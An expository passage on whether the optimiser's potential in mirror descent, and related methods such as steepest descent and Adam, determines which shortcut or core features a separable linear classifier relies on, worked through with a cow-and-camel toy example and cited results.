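# Does the optimiser's potential decide which shortcut features a classifier relies on?

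## Why can a classifier without training errors rely on the wrong feature?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" or "camel" to a photograph. In machine learning, a procedure called the optimiser starts from arbitrary weights (the adjustable numbers inside the classifier) and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the classifier does on a set of labelled training examples. Often many settings of the weights label every training example correctly but give different labels to new inputs. Which of these settings training reaches then depends partly on the optimiser. In one family of optimisers, mirror descent, the user chooses a function called the potential, which determines how the optimiser converts the slope of the loss into a change in the weights. The question is whether that choice decides which features of the input the trained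 classifier relies on.

### Several lines through one picture

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph. The first, x₁, measures the animal's shape and is positive for cow-like shapes. The second, x₂, measures the background and is positive for grass and negative for sand. The training set contains a cow on grass at (1, 2), with label y = +1, and a camel on sand at (−1, −2), with label y = −1.

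A linear classifier computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts its sign. It makes no training errors when y(w·x) is positive for every example, and the training data are separable if at least one linear classifier achieves this. In this example, many weights classify both photographs correctly, including (1, 0), which uses only the shape, (0, 1), which uses only the background, and (1, 1), which uses both.

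Shape is the core feature, which predicts the label in training and in later use. Background is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but not in later use, for example in a photo of a cow on a beach.

Most real training sets contain a few exceptions. Add a close-up of a cow on sand at (3, −1) and one of a camel on grass at (−3, 1). These are minority examples, meaning training examples on which the shortcut points to the wrong label. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, divide their data in the same way, and note that a predictor using the shortcut alone has accuracy 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples.) So the exceptions rule out the weights (0, 1). They do not rule out a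 heavy use of the background:

| Weights | Cow on grass (1, 2) | Cow on sand (3, −1) | First cow, background reversed (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | −3 |

The camels are mirror images of the cows, so their scores multiplied by the label are the same. Even the weights (1, 2), which count the background double, make no training error. The last column is for a reversed test, in which the experimenter makes the shortcut point to the wrong label on every example. If ordinary photographs make up 95% of the set, the weights (1, 1) are 100% accurate in training and 5% accurate in the reversed test. The weights differ in their core share, which is the fraction of a training example's score that comes from the core feature. For the cow on grass, it is 1 under the weights (1, 0), a third under (1, 1) and a fifth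 under (1, 2).

### Shortcuts in practice

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three features could separate the classes: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the objects. A held-out test set drawn from the same source as the training data therefore does not reveal this kind of shortcut.

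In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking images from these two systems by hospital alone therefore predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) A network could also identify the hospital system from the image, with over 99.9% accuracy for both. The pneumonia network trained on pooled data from the two systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

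That drop could have other causes, such as different patients or different labelling. Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence by resampling the training data so that only the pneumonia rate at each hospital varied. A network trained with a roughly tenfold difference between the hospitals did better on new images from those hospitals than one trained with equal rates, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. These networks made errors, so they lie outside the separable setting, but they clearly relied on the shortcut.

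Making a model larger does not reliably fix the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images to text. One test, UrbanCars, shows city cars and country cars against city or country backgrounds, beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model's score is its accuracy on the combination it classifies worst. Across the models, size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, but only 0.05 with this worst-case score. In matched comparisons where only size changed, the larger model scored 4.2 points lower on average, but it scored higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, which suggests that size has no dependable effect rather than a harmful one. The amount of training data correlated more strongly with the worst-case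 score, at 0.41. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so claims about frontier systems need separate evidence.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models from 2025 on the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10%. This shows that the wording of the questions gives answers away, but not how much a model relies on the wording when it also has the image. Hand-picking questions does not obviously help. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), researchers selected medical questions to contain no textual cues, and most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing.

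In language models, the shortcut can be grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained the OLMo-2 models further on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter version then completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern and 93% when key words were swapped for their opposites, but only 40% when the pattern came from another area. Random words of the right grammatical type lowered accuracy to 13%, so the paper's most striking example, a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is less typical.

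### Why the loss does not choose

The losses most often used in classification do not determine which separating line is best. An example's score on the correct side is u = y(w·x). The exponential loss, e^(−u), and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), both get smaller as u grows but never reach zero. The training loss L(w) is the sum of the chosen loss over the examples.

Multiplying separating weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same and makes every score ten times as large. On the four photographs, the exponential loss falls from 0.84 at (1, 0) to 0.00009 at (10, 0), and from 0.37 at (1, 1) to 0.000000004 at (10, 10). The two directions give different losses at a fixed length, but long enough weights in either direction bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

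Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a short proof that no finite weights minimise such a loss. If weights w* separate the data, the rate at which the loss changes in the direction w* is a sum with one term per training example. Each term is the slope of the loss at that example's score, which is always negative, multiplied by y(w*·x), which is always positive. Every term is therefore negative, so the sum is never zero and the loss is not flat at any finite weights. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient (the vector of slopes), and if the steps are small enough, the gradient approaches zero. This can happen only if the weights grow without limit, and the score of every training example then does too.

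The predictions depend only on the direction of w, w/‖w‖, because its length doesn't affect the sign of w·x. The argument so far doesn't determine which direction training ends up with. Training could reduce the loss to zero by scaling up the first separating w it reached, without changing its direction.

Within a fixed kind of model, the solution that training reaches depends on the algorithm's implicit bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The simplest example uses the squared loss, which has finite minima. If gradient descent starts from zero, its weights are always a combination of the training inputs, and the only such combination that fits the data perfectly is the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean length. The bias is not always this simple. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent*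 (Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), which is exactly zero once u reaches 1. From the same starting point, gradient descent stops at the weights (1, 2, 1) with step size 2 and at (2, 1, 3) with step size 3. Geirhos and colleagues list the architecture, the training data and the loss as influences alongside the optimiser, and point out that a convolutional network, by its design, could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons.

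### Norms and margins

Theorems about implicit bias on separable data describe the limiting direction by its margin, and a margin requires a way to measure the size of the weights. A norm is such a measure. For weights w₁, …, w_d the common ones are:

- the l1 norm, ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d|
- the l2 or Euclidean norm, ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + … + w_d²)
- the l∞ norm, ‖w‖∞ = the largest of |w₁|, …, |w_d|
- the general lp norm, ‖w‖ₚ = (|w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p), for any p of at least 1

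The lp norm is the l1 norm at p = 1 and the l2 norm at p = 2, and it approaches the l∞ norm as p grows. Each norm has a unit ball, the set of weights of size at most 1. With two weights, the l1 ball is a diamond with corners on the axes, where one weight is zero. The l2 ball is a disc, and the l∞ ball is a square with corners on the diagonals, where both weights have the same size. As p rises from 1 to 2, the sides of the diamond bulge outwards until it becomes the disc, and above 2 the disc swells towards the square.

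The margin of a classifier in a given norm is its smallest correct-side score on the training set, for weights of unit size:

margin(w) = min over i of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖

Two norms can rank the same classifiers differently. For the first two photographs, the cow on grass and the camel on sand, the background-only weights (0, 1) have a score of 2 and size 1 in every norm, so their margin is always 2. The weights (1, 1) have a score of 3, and their margin is 1.5 in the l1 norm, 2.12 in the l2 norm and 3 in the l∞ norm.

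The maximum-margin classifier in a norm is often easier to describe as the weights with the smallest norm among all those that give every training example a score of at least 1. The two descriptions are equivalent because if we rescale any separating weights so that their lowest score is exactly 1, their norm becomes 1 divided by the margin. The smallest norm therefore corresponds to the largest margin.

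### The potential

Gradient descent adds its step directly to the weights: w_new = w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η the step size. Mirror descent makes a detour. It needs a potential φ, a strictly convex function of the weights (one that curves upwards in every direction), and its update is

∇φ(w_new) = ∇φ(w) − η∇L(w)

The algorithm converts the weights into the numbers ∇φ(w), takes the gradient step on those numbers, and then converts the result back into weights. Because φ is strictly convex, no two settings of the weights have the same ∇φ, so the conversion back is unambiguous. If φ(w) = ½‖w‖₂², then ∇φ(w) = w, so the conversions change nothing and the update is gradient descent. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) lists this case along with others, including entropy and general quadratic potentials.

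A useful family is φ(w) = (1/p)(|w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p) with p above 1, which contains gradient descent at p = 2. Start from the weights (1, 2) and let the gradient step add 1 to each converted number:

| p | Converted weights | After the step | New weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (1, 1.41) | (2, 2.41) | (4, 5.83) | (3, 3.83) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 8) | (2, 9) | (1.26, 2.08) | (0.26, 0.08) |

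The slope of the loss is the same in each row. With p = 1.5 the larger weight gains more, and with p = 4 the smaller one does. With infinitely small steps, mirror descent becomes mirror flow, which Gunasekar and colleagues write as dw/dt = −(∇²φ(w))⁻¹∇L(w). The term ∇²φ is the curvature of the potential, and weights move slowly where it is high. For p = 4 the curvature in each weight is 3w², so larger weights move more slowly.

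Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion (2024) acknowledge in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data* that practitioners hardly ever run mirror descent on neural networks. They justify studying it by pointing to analyses of several simple networks, which have repeatedly found that plain gradient descent implicitly performs mirror descent. They also ran mirror descent with three potentials on one small two-dimensional dataset. The loss went to zero each time, but each run approached a different separating line.

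### Two questions in one

So changing the potential can change the line. To say that the potential determines the classifier is a stronger claim, because the same training data and potential would then have to give the same final direction for any starting weights and step size.

Classifiers can have different weights and still rely on the same feature, so the optimiser's potential can affect the weights without affecting which feature the classifier relies on. In the reversed test, the weights (1, 1) and (1, 2) both mislabel every ordinary photograph, so switching from one to the other would not correct any of these errors. The weights (3, 1) label all of these photographs correctly, although the classifier still uses the background to some extent.

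## Which separating classifier does each potential select?

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent, whose potential is ½‖w‖₂², selects the classifier with the largest margin in the l2 norm. Soudry and colleagues proved that on separable data its weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the weight vector with the smallest l2 norm that gives every training example a score of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and otherwise grows no faster than log log t, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ. This holds for any starting weights and any step size below a limit that depends on the data.

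On the four photographs, ŵ is (3/7, 2/7), in the direction (3, 2), and it gives the cow on grass and the cow on sand equal scores. These weights still rely on the background enough to mislabel the cow on grass if its background feature had the opposite sign. Its features would then be (1, −2), which the weights (3, 2) score as 3 − 4 = −1.

The theorem covers classifiers without an intercept, a constant b added to the score. One can add an intercept as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, but the limit then minimises ‖w‖₂² + b², whereas a standard support vector machine does not penalise b. In the experiments of Soudry and colleagues, neither momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) nor random batches changed the limiting direction, but Adam, which divides each slope by a running estimate of its size, ended up in a different direction.

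### Why only the closest examples matter

Pesme and colleagues give a short derivation that works for gradient descent and then extends to other potentials. Write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ for an example multiplied by its label, so that its score is sᵢ = w·zᵢ. For the exponential loss, the negative gradient is

−∇L(w) = Σ e^(−sᵢ) zᵢ = L(w) Σ qᵢzᵢ, with qᵢ = e^(−sᵢ)/L(w)

The number qᵢ is the share of the total loss that comes from example i, so the shares add up to 1. Mirror flow then becomes

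d∇φ(w)/dt = L(w) Σ qᵢzᵢ

The factor L(w) slows the flow down as the loss shrinks, but it does not alter the path. The derivation therefore switches to a clock τ that advances by L(w) dt, which removes the factor. Adding up the changes from the start and dividing by τ gives

∇φ(w)/τ = ∇φ(w₀)/τ + Σ q̄ᵢzᵢ

where w₀ is the starting point and q̄ᵢ is the average of qᵢ so far. The clock runs to infinity, so the term with the starting point vanishes. In the limit, the converted weights ∇φ(w) point in the direction of a weighted average of the examples.

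Most of these averages are zero in the limit, and only the examples with the lowest score, the support vectors, keep a share. The ratio of two shares is e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)), and the difference between the scores grows with the length of w. If two examples score 1 and 1.5 when w has length 1, the second example's share is 0.7% of the first one's at length 10 and 0.005% at length 20.

The derivation has a gap here. Pesme and colleagues replace the averages q̄ᵢ with the limit of the shares along a sequence of times at which the shares converge, but an average also depends on all the times in between. The gap does not affect the result if the direction of w converges, because the shares of the more distant examples are then close to zero at every late time, and so are their averages. The derivation therefore identifies the only direction to which the flow can converge, but does not prove that it converges.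 The proof by Soudry and colleagues for gradient descent uses a different argument.

The last step is to compare this limit with the maximum-margin problem of minimising ½‖w‖₂² while keeping every score at least 1. A solution must meet the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. Here they require that w = Σ αᵢzᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and αᵢ is positive only for examples that score exactly 1. The problem is convex, so weights that meet these conditions are the solution, and there is only one. For gradient flow, ∇φ(w) = w, so the limiting direction is a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients. After rescaling, it meets the KKT conditions.

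The shares of the four photographs settle at 9/13 for the cow on grass and its mirror-image camel together, and 4/13 for the cow on sand and its mirror image. The weighted average of (1, 2) and (3, −1) is then (21/13, 14/13), which has the direction (3, 2). Both cows' scores grow without limit, but the score for the cow on sand stays higher by about log(9/4) = 0.81, which keeps the shares in that proportion.

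In *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) show that each step of gradient descent on the classifier's weights is exactly a mirror descent step on the shares, the weights of the examples. For the exponential loss, raising an example's score by 1 divides its share by e, and all the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1.

The derivation depends on the tail of the loss, meaning its shape at high scores. If the slope of the loss shrinks like a power of the score, u^(−b), the ratio of two examples' influence is (sᵢ/sⱼ)^(−b), which stays the same however long w becomes. With scores of 1 and 1.5 and b = 2, the more distant example always has 44% of the other's influence. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) prove in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* that the weights can then approach a direction whose margin is much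 smaller than the largest possible. In their example, as the number of examples n grows, the largest possible margin stays constant while the margin of the limiting direction shrinks like n^(−1/(b+1)). The logistic loss behaves like e^(−u) at high scores, so it leads to the same classifier as the exponential loss.

### Powers of the lp norm

For any p above 1, mirror descent with the potential (1/p)‖w‖ₚ^p selects the classifier with the largest margin in the lp norm. *Mirror Descent Maximizes Generalized Margin and Can Be Implemented Efficiently* (Sun, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) proved this for sufficiently small finite steps.

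We can check this result with the first two photographs. Multiplied by their labels, the cow on grass and the camel on sand are both (1, 2), so the weighted average of the examples is always (1, 2). Starting from zero, the converted weights are exactly τ(1, 2). This potential converts a positive weight w to w^(p−1), so the weights always have the direction (1, 2^(1/(p−1))), which is (1, 4) for p = 1.5, (1, 2) for gradient descent (p = 2) and (1, 1.26) for p = 4. A low p concentrates the weights on the feature with the larger value, here the background, and a high p makes them more equal.

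The proof uses the Bregman divergence, a measure of distance that comes from the potential:

D(w, v) = φ(w) − φ(v) − ∇φ(v)·(w − v)

The Bregman divergence between w and v is the height of φ at w above its tangent at v. For gradient descent, it is half the squared Euclidean distance. When some finite weights fit the data perfectly, every sufficiently small step of mirror descent reduces the divergence between them and the current weights. In classification no finite weights have zero loss, so Sun and colleagues use a target that grows with the current weights. They take the direction in which weights of a large fixed lp norm have the lowest loss, and scale it to about the norm of the current weights. The divergence between this target and the current weights may grow, but more slowly than the p-th power of the norm. Scaling both arguments by c multiplies the divergence by c^p, so after rescaling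 to unit norm the divergence goes to zero, and the two directions coincide in the limit.

They also checked the prediction numerically, on 15 random points with 100 features each. They ran 250,000 steps with each of several values of p and rescaled every classifier so that its lowest score was 1. If the theorem describes these runs, the classifier trained with a given p should be the smallest in the matching norm. The table gives the amount by which each classifier exceeds the smallest of the four:

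| Norm used to measure size | Trained with p = 1.1 | Trained with p = 2 | Trained with p = 3 | Trained with p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1.1 | smallest | 14% | 34% | 60% |
| l2 | 30% | smallest | 6% | 19% |
| l3 | 59% | 3% | smallest | 7% |
| l10 | 148% | 40% | 13% | smallest |

In every norm, the classifier trained with the matching p is the smallest of the four. Comparing only these four classifiers does not show how close each one came to the true minimum.

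Sun and colleagues (2023) extended the theorem to every homogeneous potential, one where φ(cw) = |c|^β φ(w) for some fixed β > 1. The margin is then measured in the norm whose unit ball is, up to a constant factor, the set where φ(w) ≤ 1. β itself does not affect the limit, so (1/p)‖w‖ₚ^p and ½‖w‖ₚ² select the same classifier. However, with (1/p)‖w‖ₚ^p a program can update each weight without knowing the others, so the method takes about as much computation as gradient descent.

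### Potentials that change shape

The level sets of a homogeneous potential (the curves or surfaces on which it is constant) have the same shape at every size. For most other potentials, the shape changes with distance from the origin. An example is ¼‖w‖₄⁴ + ½‖w‖₂², which converts each weight w into w³ + w. The term w dominates near zero, where the method behaves like gradient descent, and w³ dominates far from zero. On the first two photographs, the background weight is 1.95 times the shape weight at τ = 0.1 and 1.26 times at τ = 1,000, which is almost the limit for p = 4.

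Because the weights grow without limit, the shape far from the origin determines the final direction. Pesme and colleagues make this precise as follows. For each level c, take the set of weights where φ(w) is at most c, and shrink it until its farthest point is at distance 1 from the origin. If these shrunken sets approach a fixed set S as c grows, S is the horizon shape of the potential. The horizon function is the norm with S as its unit ball:

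φ∞(w) = the smallest r > 0 for which w/r lies in S

This norm may be asymmetric, meaning that w and −w can have different sizes. Mirror flow selects the maximum-margin classifier in the norm φ∞.

This result follows from the earlier derivation with one change. The gradient ∇φ(w) is perpendicular to the level set through w. Far from the origin, the shrunken level set is close to the boundary of S, so the direction of ∇φ(w) approaches a perpendicular to that boundary. The maximum-margin problem in the norm φ∞ requires a combination of support vectors to be perpendicular to the boundary in the same way. At a corner of S many directions count as perpendicular, so a norm such as l1 can lead to weights that are exactly zero in the limit.

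There is a simple formula when the potential treats all weights alike, φ(w) = f(w₁) + … + f(w_d), and f is the same for w and −w. Up to a constant factor,

φ∞(w) = the limit of f⁻¹(φ(cw))/c as c goes to infinity

The inverse f⁻¹ turns the value of the potential back into a length. If f(w) = |w|^p/p, the expression equals ‖w‖ₚ at every c.

For the cosh entropy, f(w) = cosh(w) − 1, which grows like e^|w|/2. At the weights (30, 20), the first weight contributes about 22,000 times as much to the potential as the second. The largest weight therefore dominates the potential far from the origin, so the horizon function is the l∞ norm.

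The hyperbolic entropy has f(w) = w arcsinh(w) − √(w² + 1) + 1, where arcsinh is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine, sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2. For large w, f(w) is about |w|(log 2|w| − 1). The bracketed factor is 14.6 at a weight of 3 million and 14.2 at 2 million, so the potential is nearly proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Its horizon function is the l1 norm.

Pesme and colleagues compared these two potentials and gradient descent in the experiment described earlier, and each run approached the classifier that the theorem predicts.

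Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, include a constant λ in the hyperbolic entropy and also study powers of the lp norm with an added quadratic term. Changing λ changes the horizon function by at most a constant factor, although a large λ can greatly delay convergence. The table lists the cases, and its last column gives the limiting direction on the first two photographs when training starts from zero.

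| Potential φ(w) | Converted weights, for positive w | Norm for the margin | Limiting direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½‖w‖₂² | w | l2 | (1, 2) |
| (1/p)‖w‖ₚ^p, p > 1 | w^(p−1) | lp | (1, 2^(1/(p−1))) |
| (1/p)‖w‖ₚ^p + (λ/2)‖w‖₂², p > 2 | w^(p−1) + λw | lp | (1, 2^(1/(p−1))) |
| ½wᵀPw, P positive definite | Pw | √(wᵀPw) | P⁻¹(1, 2) |
| Σ [wⱼ arcsinh(wⱼ/√λ) − √(wⱼ² + λ)] | arcsinh(w/√λ) | l1 | (0, 1) |
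| Σ [cosh(wⱼ) − 1] | sinh(w) | l∞ | (1, 1) |

The entries for the two entropies follow from ∇φ(w) = τ(1, 2). With the cosh entropy, the shape weight is arcsinh(τ) and the background weight is arcsinh(2τ). Both keep growing with τ while their difference approaches log 2, so the ratio of background to shape falls from 1.64 at τ = 1 to 1.09 at τ = 1,000 and approaches 1. With the hyperbolic entropy and λ = 1, the weights are sinh(τ) and sinh(2τ). The background weight is 3.1 times the shape weight at τ = 1 and 148 times at τ = 5, and the ratio keeps growing without bound, so in the limit the classifier uses only the background.

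Many potentials therefore lead to the same classifier in the limit. Changing a potential only near the origin alters the path of training but not the classifier that training converges to.

### When the theorem applies

Besides separable data and an exponential tail, the result of Pesme and colleagues requires, among other conditions, a smooth potential with positive curvature everywhere. The pure power with p = 4 fails this requirement only at w = 0, where its curvature 3w² is zero. Adding a small quadratic term, as Jacobs and Montúfar do, makes the curvature positive there without changing the norm.

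The gradient of the potential must also grow without limit as the weights do. Otherwise the clock τ may stop at a finite value, and the term with the starting point does not vanish. Pesme and colleagues point out that the potentials of diagonal linear networks with more than two layers violate this condition, and that the horizon function can predict the wrong classifier for those networks. Negative entropy, Σ (wⱼ log wⱼ − wⱼ), is outside the theorem because it is defined only for positive weights.

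The theorem requires the horizon shape to have some width in every direction. Every potential built from finitely many polynomials, exponentials and logarithms has a horizon shape, but the shape can be flat. The paper's example is φ(x, y) = x² + y⁴. The set where φ is at most 10,000 reaches 100 along the x-axis and 10 along the y-axis, and the set where φ is at most 100 million reaches 10,000 and 100. As the level grows, the shrunken sets collapse onto a line segment along the x-axis. The horizon function is then infinite for any weights with y ≠ 0, and the theorem makes no prediction.

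One can still solve particular cases by hand. On the first two photographs, with x as the shape weight and y as the background weight, the equation (2x, 4y³) = τ(1, 2) gives x = τ/2 and y = (τ/2)^(1/3). As τ grows, the direction approaches (1, 0), the shape alone. If the two powers in the potential are exchanged, it approaches the background alone. This flattening cannot happen when the potential applies the same even function f to every weight and f meets the other conditions.

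Finally, the maximum-margin classifier must be unique. It always is when the unit ball has no flat sides, as with the lp norms for p strictly between 1 and ∞. The l1 and l∞ balls have flat sides, so several classifiers can tie. Suppose the training set is one cow at (1, 1) and one camel at (−1, −1), so shape and background are equally strong. All weights (a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1 then have an l1 margin of 1. Under mirror flow with the hyperbolic entropy and λ = 1, the weights approach the direction (1, 1) if they start from zero, but (2.41, 1) if they start from (1, 0). With the same potential and data, the core share is 50% in the first run and 71% in the second. Exact ties are rare with real-valued measurements, and assuming that the examples are in general position is enough to exclude them.

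Pesme and colleagues prove their theorem only for infinitely small steps. They expect it to extend to mirror descent with finite steps, and Sun and colleagues have shown that it does for homogeneous potentials.

### Why the starting point matters in regression

Regression models predict a number and are usually trained to minimise the squared error. If some finite weights fit the data perfectly, training can reach them. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that mirror descent then converges to the perfect fit with the smallest Bregman divergence D(w, w₀) from the starting weights w₀. If training starts at the minimum of the potential φ, this is the perfect fit with the smallest φ(w).

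In regression, as in classification, each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the converted weights ∇φ(w), so ∇φ(w) − ∇φ(w₀) is always such a combination. This difference converges to a finite value in regression, so the starting point w₀ still influences the result, whereas in classification it grows without limit and outweighs ∇φ(w₀).

A linear model trained by gradient descent on the single input (1, 2), with a target of 5, converges to the weights (1, 2) from (0, 0) and to (3.4, 0.8) from (3, 0). Both solutions predict 5 exactly, but the first feature supplies 20% of the prediction when training starts at (0, 0) and 68% when it starts at (3, 0). If the task is instead to classify (1, 2) as a cow, training from (3, 0) gives the weights (3 + τ, 2τ), where τ is the multiple of (1, 2) that training has added. At τ = 1,000 the weights are (1,003, 2,000), and the starting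 point has almost no effect on their direction.

In regression, the final fit depends on the whole potential, including its shape near the origin. Changing λ in the hyperbolic entropy can therefore change that fit, but it does not change the limit in classification. Sun and colleagues relate the two settings by treating classification as a sequence of regression-like problems with ever larger solutions, in which the influence of the starting point shrinks to zero.

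### Steepest descent

The optimisers that practitioners use for large networks resemble steepest descent more than mirror descent. Steepest descent needs a norm rather than a potential. At each step it chooses the change v that minimises

∇L(w)·v + ½‖v‖²

and then multiplies v by the step size. In the l2 norm this is gradient descent. In the l1 norm it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope. In the l∞ norm it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, up or down. For a matrix of weights one can use the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Adam resembles sign descent, and Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, resembles steepest descent in the spectral norm.

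In mirror flow, the velocity depends on the current weights as well as the gradient. If the negative gradient is (1, 2) and the potential is ¼‖w‖₄⁴, the velocity is (0.33, 0.17) at the weights (1, 2) but (0.08, 0.67) at (2, 1). Sign descent moves in the direction (1, 1) from both points. *HORST* (2026) points out that the methods also respond differently to the gradient's size. At fixed weights, the velocity in mirror flow is proportional to the gradient and has no upper limit. In the normalised form of steepest descent, the step has a bounded size and stays the same when the gradient doubles.

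Steepest descent in the quadratic norm √(wᵀPw) has the same updates as mirror descent with the potential ½wᵀPw. For other norms, the two methods take different paths, but on separable data they often converge to the same direction. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that with the exponential loss and suitably bounded steps, steepest descent in any norm approaches the largest margin in that norm, from any starting point. If the maximum-margin classifier is unique, the weights approach its direction. The bound on the steps is necessary because coordinate descent that always takes the step that most reduces the loss can converge to a direction whose l1 margin is below the maximum.

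Sun and colleagues combine this theorem with their own to conclude that mirror descent with the potential ‖w‖^β, for any β above 1, has the same implicit bias as steepest descent in the norm ‖w‖. The norm must be smooth and have no flat sides, which excludes l1 and l∞, but the hyperbolic entropy covers l1 and the cosh entropy covers l∞. On the first two photographs, sign descent from zero moves along (1, 1), the limit for the cosh entropy. Coordinate descent changes only the background weight, so its direction is the limit for the hyperbolic entropy.

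The agreement does not extend to regression. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in the l4/3 norm on two data points with three features, starting from zero, and different step sizes led to different perfect fits. Even with infinitely small steps, the limit was not the fit with the smallest l4/3 norm. So the potential ‖w‖^β can substitute for steepest descent only where the weights grow without limit.

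Rescaling each slope by its past values can also give the starting point a lasting influence in classification. AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, divides each slope by the square root of the sum of its squared past values. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that this sum stays finite on separable data because the slopes shrink so quickly. The early slopes therefore affect the scaling permanently, and the final direction can depend on the starting weights and the step size.

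Adam's limit depends on the small stability constant that prevents division by zero. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), earlier theorems show that Adam reaches the largest l∞ margin without the constant, but approaches the l2 maximum-margin classifier if the constant is fixed and positive. In the second case, the slopes eventually become much smaller than the constant, so Adam divides them all by nearly the same number, which makes it a form of gradient descent.

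Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent*, studied what happens when the constant shrinks during training. They left out Adam's running averages, so that each weight changes by the step size times −g/(|g| + ε), where g is its slope. The constant ε decreases as e^(−κS), where S is the sum of the step sizes so far. For the exponential loss and suitably decreasing steps, they proved that w/S approaches the vector u that minimises

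Σ [−|uⱼ| − log(1 − |uⱼ|)]

while giving every example a score of at least κ. When κ is close to zero, the result is close to the l2 maximum-margin classifier. As κ rises to the largest possible l∞ margin, it approaches the l∞ one. On the first two photographs that largest margin is 3, and κ = 1.5 leads to the direction (1, 1.44), between (1, 2) and (1, 1).

The proof shows that the method is equivalent to a mirror method on the weights of the examples, much as Ji and Telgarsky found for gradient descent. A single optimiser can thus reach a range of classifiers, depending on how quickly one small constant shrinks. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the result carries over to Adam with its running averages. It would if the average difference between Adam's steps and the simpler method's steps went to zero, but in their experiments the difference did not go to zero.

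## When does changing the potential change the feature that is used?

In the example of the cow on grass and the camel on sand, the lp norms select different directions, from (0, 1) at p = 1 to (1, 1) at p = ∞, but the core share ranges only from 0 to a third. All these classifiers mislabel both animals when the backgrounds are reversed, so the choice of p never changes which feature decides the label in this example. Each feature here is a single number, and the background is the larger one. The choice of p can change which feature decides the label when a feature occupies several coordinates, as most image features do.

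### A spread-out core and a concentrated shortcut

Suppose every training input is its label times a fixed vector z. The vector has a core feature of size c on each of k coordinates and a shortcut of size s on one further coordinate:

x = yz, with z = (c, c, …, c, s)

For example, k weak measurements might describe the animal's shape, and one strong measurement might describe the background. There are no minority examples, and either feature alone separates the data.

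Every training example has the same correct-side score, w·z. The maximum-margin classifier in the lp norm is therefore the w of unit norm with the largest w·z. At this maximum, the gradient of w·z is a multiple of the gradient of ‖w‖ₚ^p. The gradient of w·z is z, and the gradient of ‖w‖ₚ^p has the entries p·wⱼ^(p−1), so wⱼ^(p−1) is proportional to zⱼ. If q is the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1, then 1/(p−1) = q − 1, and the solution is

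wⱼ proportional to zⱼ^(q−1)

Each core coordinate adds c·c^(q−1) = c^q to the score, and the shortcut adds s^q. Therefore

core share = k c^q / (k c^q + s^q)

When p is close to 1, q is very large, and the largest entry of z outweighs all the others. At p = ∞, q is 1, and each feature is measured by the sum of its entries.

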